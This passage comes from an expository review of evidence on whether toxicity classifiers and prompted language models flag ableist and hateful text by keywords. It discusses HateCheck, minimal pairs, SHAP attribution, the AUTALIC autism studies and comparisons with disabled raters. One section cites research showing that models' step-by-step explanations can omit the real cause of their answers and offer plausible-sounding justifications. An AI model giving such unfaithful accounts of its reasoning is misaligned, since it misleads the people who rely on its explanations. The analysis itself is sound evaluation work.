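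A model that relies on keywords can still do well under this design. HateCheck, for example, contrasts "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants", and a model that reacted only to the word "hate" would classify both correctly. Röttger and colleagues also note that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

Current models do much better, and on HateCheck, at least, they no longer ignore how a word is used. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966, compared with about 0.69 for Perspective in 2020. Even MiniMax, the weakest of the four overall, correctly classified about 84% of the sentences that quote hate to oppose it.

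Some of the improvement may come from models having seen HateCheck in training, since it has been public for years. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) noted that Flan-T5 was the only one of the three models they tested on HateCheck that had certainly not seen it in training. They also found that changing the definition of hate speech in the prompt changed the results, but not in the same way for every model. A result from a prompted LLM is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the model.

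Wang and Song turned HateCheck's templates into minimal pairs by taking the 421 that exist for all seven groups and changing only the group. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups. For example, it did not flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the version about trans people. The name of the group must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. This word effect led to misses that were not visible in the overall accuracy of about 96%.

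They then added HateCheck's own definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt to check whether the model was merely using a different standard. The gap for women shrank from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. For immigrants, the gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and Hy4's explanations mentioned that the definition doesn't list immigrants. So the definition did affect the model, and the lack of a stated standard can't be the main reason for the gap for women. This check is easy to run and would help in studies of ableism, where models often receive less guidance than the annotators did.

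### Deletion and attribution

Minimal pairs require someone to write a matching sentence, but deletion works on any text. The researcher removes one word, scores the text again and attributes the difference to that word. If a post scores 0.9 with "aspie" and 0.3 without it, the researcher attributes 0.6 to "aspie".

Deleting a keyword can leave a broken sentence, such as "I'm an, and parties wear me out", which a model may score strangely because its training data contained few like it. Deletion also changes the meaning, since this sentence is no longer about autism. A fall in the score could mean that the model relied on the word, or that it responded correctly to the change in topic.

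Deleting one word at a time also fails when either of two words is enough to produce a high score. For example, a post with two slurs might score 0.9 with both, 0.9 with either one and 0.1 with neither. Deleting either slur alone doesn't change the score, so each gets zero credit, although together they account for 0.8 of the 0.9.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, deals with this problem by borrowing Shapley values from game theory. It imagines adding the words to an empty text one by one, in every possible order, and credits each word with the average change in the score when it arrives. In the example, a slur that arrives first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and one that arrives second adds nothing:

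credit for each slur = (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4

The two credits add up to 0.8, the full difference. A twenty-word text has over a million possible combinations of words, so in practice programs estimate the credits from a sample of those combinations.

Hartmann and colleagues ran SHAP on the texts that the five services had mislabelled. This took over a million queries, and two of the services needed two weeks of continuous requests. Words such as "gay" and "jews" had made harmless texts more likely to be flagged. In the hateful texts that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" had lowered the scores. That result would have been hard to get from minimal pairs, because a researcher has to suspect a word before swapping it.

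It has several gaps as evidence of cause, though. The method replaced missing words with a placeholder, so most of the texts it scored were as unnatural as the ones that deletion produces. Some of the most influential "words" were fragments such as "ded" and "uts". The researchers analysed only errors, so we can't tell whether "gay" raised scores more in false alarms than in correct flags.

Two of the researchers also used the credits as a guide when they sorted a sample of the errors by type. If only the name of a group was highlighted in an otherwise neutral sentence, they classed the false alarm as bias against that name. These cases made up between 6% and 27% of the sampled false alarms, depending on the service. Because these percentages depend partly on SHAP, they can't independently confirm it.

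A deeper limitation is that SHAP gives each word a single number. The important finding about Model A was that "aspies" cancelled most of the effect of "He's wrong". A list of SHAP values would show a large number for "aspies" and a smaller one for "He's wrong", but not that "aspies" had reduced the effect of "He's wrong".

### Asking the model why

The easiest test for a prompted LLM is to ask it to explain its label. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues compared models' short explanations with those of human annotators, and this comparison provides part of their evidence for keyword matching. However, an explanation of under five words has room for little beyond the most conspicuous word in the sentence. And if a model writes its label first, the explanation can't have helped to produce it.

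A model's explanation may not reveal that it relied on a keyword, even if it writes the explanation before choosing a label. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions even when it was wrong. Their step-by-step reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer. A model whose label depended on a slur could likewise justify the label by discussing the speaker's tone.

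Chance and Chang found something similar with slurs. They asked models whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory, then repeated the question with definitions of the two uses. The new explanations used many words from the definitions. "Reclamatory" had not stood out in any of the earlier explanations, but once it was in the prompt, it became the most characteristic term in explanations for calling the n-word *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions themselves. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, and a model could in principle reach the same label through different reasoning. Still, explanations that take their wording so easily from the prompt are poor evidence of what produced the label.

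Similarly, in the autism research, Rizvi and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt changed the models' stated reasons but barely changed their average kappa, which rose from 0.155 to 0.161.

Explanations are more useful when they can be checked with minimal pairs. Given HateCheck's definition of hate speech, DeepSeek Flash did not flag "I really am just going to murder that woman". Its explanation was that the threat "does not target her for being a member of a protected group". That principle is sensible, but it can't be the whole reason for the label, because the model flagged the same threat against members of all six other groups. Wang and Song therefore treat explanations as a model's stated criteria, which may differ from the ones it applies.

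They also report explanations in which MiniMax identified a derogatory phrase as a quotation but flagged it anyway. Taken at face value, these explanations show that the model detected the context but didn't treat it as a reason to leave the phrase unflagged. To test whether the derogatory wording caused the flag, one could replace the quoted phrase with an equally hostile claim in politer words. If MiniMax still flagged the sentence, it would probably be applying a rule against repeating hateful claims; otherwise, the derogatory wording would be the more likely cause.

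### Which test to believe

When the tests give conflicting results, minimal pairs that vary both word and stance deserve the most weight, because they change one thing at a time and leave a normal sentence. Deletion comes next, because it also changes the input but damages the text, and SHAP repeats that damage many times. The scores for each category in a test suite are weaker evidence of cause, because the hateful and harmless sentences usually differ in several ways, though matched templates can make a suite as strong as minimal pairs. Errors on ordinary posts are weaker still, and a model's own explanation is most useful for deciding what to test.

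The order is nearly reversed for estimating how often a problem occurs. Ordinary posts are the best guide, and invented sentences about a boss and his opinions are a poor one. A good compromise is to edit real posts, as Hutchinson and colleagues did when they inserted disability phrases into sentences from Reddit. They varied only the phrase, so their results measure the effect of the phrase. To measure the effect of stance as well, researchers would have to rewrite each post so that its author rejects what the original asserts, then ask people to label both versions.

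## Language models judging anti-autistic language

Most of the evidence that language models match keywords when they judge ableism comes from one research group and one dataset. Rizvi and colleagues tested small prompted LLMs on AUTALIC's Reddit sentences in three linked studies. They mostly counted errors on ordinary posts and examined the models' stated reasons, so the studies are better evidence of how far models differ from annotators than of why they differ. The three studies share sentences and annotators, so the second and third don't independently confirm the first.

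### First scores on AUTALIC

In the paper that introduced AUTALIC, Rizvi and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2, Mistral, Llama 3 and DeepSeek. All four were small by commercial standards, with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model received a sentence along with the sentences around it, as the annotators had, and answered yes or no to whether it was ableist toward "people with autism", whether it was ableist toward "autistic people", and whether it was "anti-autistic". In a second round, the prompt also included definitions and examples from the annotators' orientation.

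| Model | F1, "people with autism" | F1, "autistic people" | F1, "anti-autistic" | F1 for the same three questions with orientation material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25, 0.24, 0.34 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55, 0.56, 0.55 |

The bag-of-words model scored 0.20. A program that flagged all 2,400 sentences would score about 0.18, because about a tenth of them are ableist. If the figures in the table are scores for the ableist class, Llama 3 did worse than that program on every question.

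Asking the models about "autistic people" instead of "people with autism" made little difference to their F1 scores, but asking about "anti-autistic" rather than "ableist" language raised the scores of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that the models don't recognise anti-autistic speech and ableism toward autistic people as the same thing. It's also possible that "anti-autistic" sounds more hostile than "ableist", so the models flagged fewer sentences and raised fewer false alarms. F1 alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

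The orientation material helped very little. Rizvi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23% for Llama 3, but its scores were so low that this amounts to a rise of about 0.05 on two questions and a fall of 0.04 on the third. DeepSeek did slightly worse with the material on all three.

DeepSeek's scores look far better than the other models', but they are hard to reconcile with the kappa of only 0.11 that Rizvi and colleagues report between DeepSeek and the human annotators. When a tenth of the sentences are ableist, an F1 of 0.58 on the ableist class implies a kappa of at least 0.5 with the same labels. Rizvi and colleagues don't state how they averaged F1. If DeepSeek's F1 is an average over the ableist and non-ableist classes, it is roughly consistent with the kappa, but then DeepSeek, like the other models, was not much good at finding ableism.

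### The 42 sentences

Rizvi and colleagues then looked for errors that disagreement among the annotators couldn't explain. They selected sentences on which the annotators were unanimous and the models disagreed with them most. Llama 3 flagged 42 of these sentences that no annotator had flagged. Each of the other models also flagged between 74% and 93% of those 42.

Of the 42 sentences, 29 came from discussions within the autistic community. In one, the writer says of Autism Speaks, a charity that many autistic people oppose, "Their perspective is that autistic people are broken". The sentence before it accuses the charity of doing enormous harm, and the one after it rejects the view that being autistic is horrible. As in "My boss says aspies can't manage people. He's wrong.", the writer reports a view in order to reject it. The models were given the neighbouring sentences and still flagged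 the one about Autism Speaks's perspective, so missing context can't explain the error.

The evidence about keywords is weaker. Only two of the 42 sentences contained slurs. Another 34 contained words with negative connotations, such as "burden", "harm" or "stupid", and Rizvi and colleagues conclude that such words tend to make models misclassify sentences. But people often use negative words when they discuss discrimination. To link the words to the errors, one would need to know what share of the harmless sentences that Llama 3 passed also contained them. If the share was similar, the words would not explain the errors.

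In the first round, the models also lacked the annotators' rule that discussions within the autistic community are not ableist. That could explain some of the 29 errors, but probably not the misclassification of the sentence about Autism Speaks, because hardly anyone who read all three sentences would call it ableist.

### Fine-tuning

The best result in the paper came from BERT, a much older and smaller model. Before training on AUTALIC, it scored an F1 of 0.43. Rizvi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80% of the labelled sentences and tested it on the other 20%, and its F1 rose to 0.90.

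Taken at face value, this means that a small model can learn the task from about 200 ableist examples and that the prompted LLMs failed mainly because they were given too few of the annotators' decisions. That would be encouraging, but there are two reasons for caution.

An F1 of 0.90 is better than the annotators would do. By the earlier estimate of how the votes fell, a typical annotator's labels have an F1 of about 0.62 against the majority label, even though that label includes the annotator's own vote. If the annotators had been unanimous on every sentence labelled ableist, the figure would still be only 0.83. A model can predict the majority label better than individual annotators do, because a majority evens out personal quirks. But about three quarters of AUTALIC's ableist labels were probably decided by two votes to one, and it would be surprising if a model could predict nearly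 all of those.

The paper also contradicts itself about false alarms. The results section credits fine-tuning with reducing them, but the discussion reports "a high false positive rate" even after fine-tuning. An F1 of 0.90 on the ableist class requires a precision of at least 0.82, so fewer than one flag in five could be wrong, which would hardly be a high rate for this task.

Both problems would disappear if 0.90 were an average over the two classes, weighted by their size. A program that labeled every sentence as not ableist would score about 0.85 on that measure, and the tuned BERT would be only a little better. We can't tell whether 0.90 is such an average without the counts of false alarms and misses. The test set was also small, with about 480 sentences, about 48 of them ableist.

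Even if the 0.90 were correct, it wouldn't show that BERT used intent or impact to classify the sentences. Wiegand and colleagues' experiment with football tweets showed that a classifier can score well on data from the same source as its training data by learning that source's peculiarities. Rizvi and colleagues did not test the tuned BERT on other data or check which words it depended on.

### Slurs, quotations and self-descriptions

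The second study, *Beyond Keywords*, makes the claim about keywords directly. It used models from the same four families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model labelled 2,121 AUTALIC sentences, with their context, and explained each decision in under five words. Two autistic graduate students labelled a separate set of sentences and wrote justifications for 52 of them. Six of the paper's authors then compared 100 of the models' labels and explanations with human reasoning.

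Rizvi and colleagues report that the models almost always labelled sentences with explicit slurs ableist, whatever the context, while the human annotators made exceptions, for example when a writer quoted somebody to disagree with them. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on keywords. But the paper gives no count for "almost always", and AUTALIC has only 25 sentences with a form of "retard", its main slur. The models could also have been judging whether the wording itself was ableist, regardless of context, which the basic prompt didn't rule out.

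The models made a similar mistake with quotations in general. They often treated a quoted sentence as the writer's belief when the context showed that it wasn't. They gave reasons such as "dismissive language", which would fairly describe the quoted opinion but not the writer's. A model that attributes the opinion to the wrong person will make this error whether or not the sentence contains an offensive word, so the cause could be a failure to follow who is speaking rather than dependence on keywords.

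In the strongest case, self-description, many of the models consistently flagged sentences with "aspie" even where writers were plainly describing themselves. The group reports the same for "autie", another nickname. Intent and impact mostly agree in these sentences, so a difference in standards is a poor explanation for the flags. Not knowing that autistic people use these words for themselves can't explain the flags in every condition either, because many of the models kept flagging "aspie" after receiving human labels that indicated otherwise. AUTALIC has 144 sentences with a form of "aspie", enough to measure the effect properly, but *Beyond Keywords* doesn't report what share of them each model flagged or how the models judged similar sentences with "autistic" in place of "aspie".

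Self-descriptions can also be ableist by the annotators' standard. One person wrote that they were very low on the scale, apparently meaning the autism spectrum, and "because of that I'm basically normal". The human annotators considered this ableist because it implies that other autistic people are not normal. Mistral's explanation described the sentence as "normalizing" different kinds of brain. Rizvi and colleagues suggest that the model associates the word "normal" with something positive, which would make it a keyword cue that lowers a score instead of raising it. That's plausible, but the annotators' rule is also subtle. They excuse a writer who calls themselves an aspie but not one who calls themselves basically normal, and a model would need to account for the reason behind that difference.

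Some of the errors were probably noise. In the sample of 100, a fifth of the sentences got a different label or explanation on a second run. For example, one Reddit user asked whether anyone had experience of working with "Magick" while having ASD (autism spectrum disorder). DeepSeek first labelled the question not ableist, then labelled it ableist because it supposedly implied that being autistic and working with magic could be difficult. The second run had a different order of sentences and two possible labels instead of three, which may have contributed. Still, when a model labels the same sentence inconsistently, it is harder to tell what its labels depend on.

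### "Deficit" and "illness"

By contrast, the models tended not to flag sentences that reflected the medical model of disability by describing autism as a deficit or an illness. Rizvi and colleagues gave them 58 in-context examples of such sentences that people had labelled anti-autistic, but the models still classified this kind of language as not ableist.

This seems to be better evidence against keyword matching than for it, although the group also attributes it to keyword matching because the sentences contain no obviously negative words. The examples repeatedly paired the conspicuous words "deficit" and "illness" with the ableist label, so a model that relied on keywords could have picked them up and flagged every sentence that contained them. That method would have been crude, but it would have matched the human labels more often.

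A better explanation is that the models learned during training to treat medical descriptions of autism as neutral fact, and that 58 examples weren't enough to change this. Rizvi and colleagues describe the models as associating the medical model of autism with neutrality. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compared how often people and language models endorsed myths about autism, and people did better on 18 of the items. The models were good at rejecting well-known biomedical misconceptions but did worse on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives. The study didn't ask models to label ableist language, but a model that accepts a myth about autistic people is probably less likely to flag a sentence that repeats it, whatever its wording.

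If a model relies too much on the word "aspie", giving it more examples of harmless uses might help. If it treats autism as an illness, those examples would make no difference, and the developer would have to give it a different view of disability through explanation or training.

### Personas and examples

*Beyond Keywords* also tested whether a model could adopt another person's point of view. In some prompts, Rizvi and colleagues gave the model a persona, such as an annotator whose very high score on the Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale meant they were very accepting of autistic people. Other personas had low scores on that scale, or high or low scores on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient. A second set of prompts replaced the persona with either the original article about the attitudes scale or a file of labels from annotators with the relevant scores. The aim was to compare a model's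 associations with a type of annotator, such as an autistic one, to what it can learn from those annotators' actual decisions.

Neither personas nor examples substantially improved agreement with the human labels. Some models flagged more or fewer sentences, but they didn't get better at choosing which ones to flag. Gemma's explanations stayed much the same under every prompt, while Llama's varied and sometimes contradicted its own labels.

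How weak the effects were is hard to judge because the results are z-scores, which compare a model with the study average but do not show how often it was right. The models may also have been unable to use all of the material. A file of 284 labelled sentences probably contains several thousand words, and the attitudes article is even longer. Small models often make poor use of long prompts, so a shorter list of well-chosen examples might have worked better.

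Rizvi and colleagues also found that the models reproduced the labels of annotators with high bias scores better than those of accepting annotators. They interpret this as evidence that the models absorbed anti-autistic bias. A simpler explanation may be that the models and the high-bias annotators both flagged many sentences. In the group's later study, one of the annotators with the most implicit bias gave nearly every sentence a label other than neutral. If that person's labels were in the "biased" set, any model that flagged too much would have matched them, even if it had not absorbed anti-autistic bias.

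### Eight models and seven prompts

The third study, *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, is the largest of the three. It ran eight models under seven prompts and scored the 56 combinations against labels that gave some annotators slightly more weight than others. On average, the models did poorly:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.118 |
| F1 | 0.237 |
| Recall | 0.531 |
| Precision | 0.173 |

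Suppose a moderator uses a model with this precision and recall on 1,000 sentences, 130 of them ableist. The model catches about 69 of the 130 (0.531 × 130). Since only 17.3% of its flags are correct, it flags about 399 sentences (69 / 0.173), of which about 330 are harmless.

| | Ableist | Not ableist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 69 | 330 | 399 |
| Model passes it | 61 | 540 | 601 |
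| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

About five of every six flags are false alarms, and the model misses nearly half of the ableist sentences. If the moderator flagged 399 sentences at random instead, about 52 would be ableist and 347 harmless. The model therefore catches 17 more ableist sentences than random flagging would and wrongly flags 17 fewer harmless ones.

Flagging all 1,000 sentences would give a precision of 0.13, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.23, almost the same as the models' average F1. The F1 from flagging everything depends on how common ableism is, and would fall to 0.18 if only a tenth of the sentences were ableist. Comparing F1 scores also makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Their average kappa was 0.118, while flagging everything would give a kappa of 0, so the models had some ability to distinguish ableist sentences from the others.

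The table is an illustration and doesn't describe any real model. Its F1 would be 0.26 and its kappa 0.08, which differ from the reported averages because average F1 and kappa can't be calculated from average precision and recall. The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. The two designed for safety work did best, although safety tuning is one suspected cause of keyword dependence. Two models are far too few to rule out that cause, especially as they differ from the others in more than their safety tuning.

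### Reclaimed terms and the speaker's position

Of the three studies, only *Annotator Positionality as Signal* reports how often models flag reclaimed terms. The models flagged such terms in 68% of the cases where "autistic-proximate" annotators did not. These were the three annotators who scored in the range typical of autistic people on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient.

By itself, the 68% doesn't show that the terms caused the flags, because the models flagged so many harmless sentences anyway. In the invented batch of 1,000, the model flags 330 of the 870 harmless sentences, or 38%. The gap between 38% and 68% suggests that reclaimed terms make a flag considerably more likely, but the comparison is rough, since the 68% comes from a sample of only 92 explanations and the 38% from averages over everything. Replacing each reclaimed term with "autistic" and rerunning the models would give a much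 better estimate with little effort.

Among the same 92 explanations, none of those produced with ordinary prompts considered whether the speaker was autistic or an outsider. With a step-by-step prompt, 13% did, which is fewer than 12 explanations because that prompt produced only part of the sample.

The low figure is more surprising because the prompt probably required the model to consider the speaker every time. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, prints prompts adapted from this study. In the step-by-step version, the model must first work out whether the speaker is an insider or an outsider and look for reclaimed terms such as "Aspie", then check whether keywords such as "retard" are part of an attack or only under discussion.

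However, the last step asks whether the sentence causes harm "regardless of the speaker's intent". A model could reasonably take this as the deciding question and explain only the harm. *Annotator Positionality as Signal* also describes the explanations as under five words long, although its printed prompts ask only for a brief explanation. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced a label. Average kappa is better evidence, and it barely changed with the step-by-step prompt, so the instruction to consider the speaker hardly improved the models' labels, whether or not they followed it.

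Another of the printed prompts might even have encouraged false alarms. Its definition-like instructions include a warning about "Aspie supremacy", the belief that people with Asperger's are intellectually superior to other autistic people. This is a real form of prejudice, but the prompt doesn't mention that people also use "aspie" harmlessly, so a model could easily treat the word itself as a sign of prejudice. Comparing the flags on "aspie" sentences with and without the warning would show whether it causes false alarms.

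### Fifteen disputed sentences

The team posted *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias* as a new version of the preprint *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, so readers looking for the earlier paper may find this one instead. Most of the new paper tests how models rewrite text rather than how they label it. The team asked models to rewrite Reddit sentences in the voice of an autistic or a neurotypical person, and many of the models produced nearly the same text for both, or produced headings and comments instead of a rewrite. The paper also includes a small comparison of how people and models reason about disputed sentences.

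Two autistic adults independently labelled 100 random sentences from AUTALIC and disagreed about 52. They discussed their disagreements and wrote down their reasoning. For 15 sentences, the team closely compared this reasoning with the explanations of models ranging from 135 million to 20 billion parameters. The team also had three other language models sort the annotators' and models' reasons into categories.

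One of the sentences was "Was autism speak good back in the day". The annotators recognised it as a sincere question about the history of Autism Speaks. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model interpreted "autism speak" as the way autistic people talk, and most of the models labelled the sentence anti-autistic. In another sentence, the writer tells a funny story about their mother's continued denial of their autism. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model flagged it on the grounds that mentioning the denial reflected a view of autism as a problem.

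In the first error, the model either lacked a piece of knowledge or failed to recognise it because of a misspelling. In the second, it attributed the mother's attitude to the writer. Neither looks like simple keyword matching. In its explanation, DeepSeek was too quick to infer a deficit view of autism, whereas *Beyond Keywords* found that earlier models ignored this view even when sentences stated it outright. The newer prompts, which tell models not to regard autism as a deficit, may explain the difference.

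A third example is more direct evidence against the models relying on keywords. The annotators noticed a slur, possibly reclaimed, in a community meme, but none of the models flagged it. If the models relied on slurs and recognised this one, at least some of them should have flagged the meme. However, they may not have known the word, as with the Southeast Asian slurs that o3 and DeepSeek missed.

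The paper concludes that no amount of prompt engineering can make up for this missing community knowledge. Fifteen sentences are far too few to support that conclusion, and the paper itself calls the work exploratory. AUTALIC's annotators had a glossary of terms and organisations, which Rizvi and colleagues say included Autism Speaks. The obvious experiment is to put the glossary in the prompt and see whether the models still misread the sentence. Even so, more knowledge doesn't guarantee a single answer, since the two autistic annotators disagreed about three of the 15 sentences.

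### How much the labels allow

Human annotators fall far short of a perfect kappa on AUTALIC, so it is not a reasonable target for models. Pairs of annotators who labelled the same sentences had an average kappa of 0.25. Based on the earlier estimate of the votes, a typical annotator would score about 0.57 against the majority label, which the first study used to evaluate most of its models. That figure is too high, because each annotator's own vote helps to decide the majority. A fair benchmark for a model lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.57, and the third study's average of 0.118 is well below that range.

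Disagreement between people makes many of the models' errors hard to interpret, but it doesn't excuse them. The 42 sentences that Llama 3 wrongly flagged are more convincing evidence of model error than any of the averages because no annotator flagged them.

### Larger models

Rizvi and colleagues tested small models that they could run with limited computing resources, a limitation that *Beyond Keywords* acknowledges. These models were not state of the art even at the time, although the conference abstract of the AUTALIC paper reports that "state-of-the-art LLMs" struggle to identify anti-autistic ableism. The largest model in the later paper on rewriting has 20 billion parameters.

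Nobody appears to have published a test of a current frontier model on AUTALIC, and the scores of small models are a poor guide to how one would perform. The models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 did far better than the systems of 2020 on HateCheck, which includes quoted and negated hate. Newer models might well handle the sentence about Autism Speaks correctly. It is less certain that they would follow the annotators in labeling it ableist to call autism a deficit, because that depends on the view of disability they learned or were given in the prompt.

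The nearest evidence comes from *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), a study of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to write short stories about disabled people, covering seven kinds of disability, including autism. They asked 110 disabled people to mark the ableist parts of the story about their own kind of disability, explain the problem and suggest a correction. They then combined these responses into one set of annotations for each story and asked more than 100 other disabled people to compare them with annotations by GPT-4o.

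The participants agreed equally with GPT-4o's annotations and the human ones, but significantly preferred GPT-4o's, citing their consistency and accessible style. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human annotations. The stories contained subtle ableism rather than slurs, such as a blind character who feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews. A model that could only look for offensive words would have found little to annotate, which suggests that GPT-4o could recognise at least some ableism from the way a story presents a disabled person.

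But readers can agree with an annotation without checking whether it missed anything, and they may prefer an explanation because it is well written. GPT-4o was also commenting on its own stories, which may be easier than judging a stranger's Reddit post. Smith and colleagues used a story only if at least two of its three pilot participants agreed that it contained ableism. Without harmless stories for comparison, the study can't show how often GPT-4o raises false alarms, or whether it would flag "I'm an aspie, and parties wear me out".

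## Ableism of all kinds: commercial classifiers and larger models

The autism studies by Rizvi and colleagues used small LLMs and covered only one disability. Phutane and colleagues tested three commercial toxicity classifiers and four larger LLMs on comments about nine disabilities. On average, the classifiers gave ableist comments low scores, as would be expected if they depended on keywords, since most of the comments were polite. The LLMs' ratings were much closer to those of disabled people, but two of the LLMs exaggerated the ableism in harmless comments.

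### The comments and the raters

Most of the 200 comments came from Twitter and Reddit, where the researchers searched for posts in which disabled people called something ableist, offensive or hateful. The set could therefore include polite remarks that someone had objected to, which a search for slurs would miss. Of the 175 ableist comments, the researchers classed 113 (65%) as implicit, meaning unintentional slights such as patronising praise and invasive questions, and the other 62 as explicit, meaning deliberately hateful comments such as slurs and threats. The two categories differ in both wording and intent, so a gap between their scores can't show whether a system responded to the wording or the intent.

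The remaining 25 comments were harmless. Some had nothing to do with disability ("Reddit is so toxic sometimes!"), and others mentioned the writer's own condition ("I can't wear masks due to a cardiac issue").

The raters, 130 disabled people and 60 people without disabilities, each scored up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rated all 200 comments 20 times, and the researchers averaged the results. Perspective, Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's Moderation API return scores for several kinds of harm, and the researchers used the highest.

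The survey and the LLM prompt specified that a disabled person was reading the comment on social media, but the classifiers received only the comment. This matters for remarks like "You should learn to be happy for other people", which doesn't mention disability and is hard to recognise as ableist without knowing who is reading it.

### Low scores for polite ableism

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Toxicity of harmless comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
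|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Azure | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |

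Elsewhere the paper gives the classifiers' average for ableist comments as 2.46, which is lower than all three of their averages in the table. A change of scale seems to explain part of the discrepancy. The paper also gives Perspective's average as 2.60, which converts from a 0–10 scale to exactly 3.34 on a 1–10 scale (1 + 0.9 × 2.60). The same conversion turns 2.46 into 3.21, still below the 3.59 implied by the table. All of these averages are far below the disabled raters' 7.07.

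Hartmann and colleagues point out that a toxicity score does not measure severity, so that gap is less informative than it looks. Comparing how each system ranked the comments avoids this problem. The rank correlation with disabled people's toxicity ratings was 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Azure and 0.57 for OpenAI's classifier. For the LLMs it ranged from 0.36 (GPT-4) to 0.51 (Gemini). Two of the classifiers seem to have ranked the comments at least as well as the LLMs did, although the classifiers' figures may include the harmless comments, which are easy to rank low. Some of the LLMs' apparent advantage probably comes from using the scale the way people do.

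All three classifiers rated implicit comments significantly lower than disabled people did. For explicit comments, Phutane and colleagues report a significant gap for Perspective and Azure but not for OpenAI. They don't give average scores for either category. Their effect sizes for the classifiers exaggerate the difference between the categories, because the calculation uses all 200 comments for each even though only 62 were explicit.

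GPT-4, Gemini and Claude also rated implicit comments as less toxic than disabled people did, but the models' ratings of explicit comments did not differ significantly from disabled people's. "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" got 9.67 from disabled people and 3.80 from GPT-4. "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" got 8.40 from disabled people and 2.60 from Gemini.

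A system that depended on offensive words would make these errors. So would one that treated toxicity as rudeness or bad intent, since neither remark is rude in tone and both speakers probably mean well. The LLMs' two sets of ratings help separate these explanations. When the question was about ableism instead of toxicity, GPT-4's average for the same ableist comments rose from 6.28 to 7.73, and Claude's rose from 6.50 to 8.23. Disabled people gave almost the same average for both questions. GPT-4 and Claude apparently detected a good deal of ableism that they, unlike the disabled people, didn't count as toxic. This difference in standards doesn't explain Gemini's results, since its ableism ratings were low too, and the classifiers have no ableism scores to compare.

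Non-disabled people also rated the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did. They presumably read whole sentences, so the most likely explanation is that many of them didn't know how such remarks come across. A model trained mostly on what non-disabled people write could have the same gap. The toxicity ratings from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly from those of the non-disabled raters, which fits this explanation.

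### High scores for harmless comments

Claude and Llama rated the harmless comments significantly more ableist than disabled people did. GPT-4's average was also slightly higher, but not significantly. In the most striking example, Claude gave a comment pointing out that "m\*dget" is a slur 6.6 and Llama gave it 6.0, while disabled people gave it 1.33.

This looks like the effect of a keyword, but the comment added only (6.6 − 1.33) / 25 ≈ 0.21 to the 1.39 gap between Claude's average and the disabled raters'. Most of the gap must come from other harmless comments, and the paper doesn't report how many of those contained offensive words.

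If comments like the one about the cardiac issue scored high, the models may have been reacting to disability as a topic. A high score for "Reddit is so toxic sometimes!" would more likely come from the prompt, which described the model as "a system that identifies harmful and toxic speech" and asked why each comment was or wasn't ableist. That wording could encourage a model to find a problem. The dataset is public, so researchers could rerun the 25 comments with a more neutral prompt. They could also replace the slur with "the m-word" and see whether Claude's rating fell.

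A model that rates everything a little too high can still be useful for telling ableist comments from harmless ones, because a moderator can raise the threshold. GPT-4's average ratings for the two kinds of comment were 5.12 points apart, compared with 4.92 for disabled people and 4.61 for Claude. Models that responded only to slurs would be unlikely to produce gaps this large, because nearly two thirds of the ableist comments were implicit.

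### Adding slurs on Twitch

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a commercial system depends on keywords. It audited AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's tool for moderating live chat, which has a separate filter for disability. The researchers set up private channels, set the filters to maximum and sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets.

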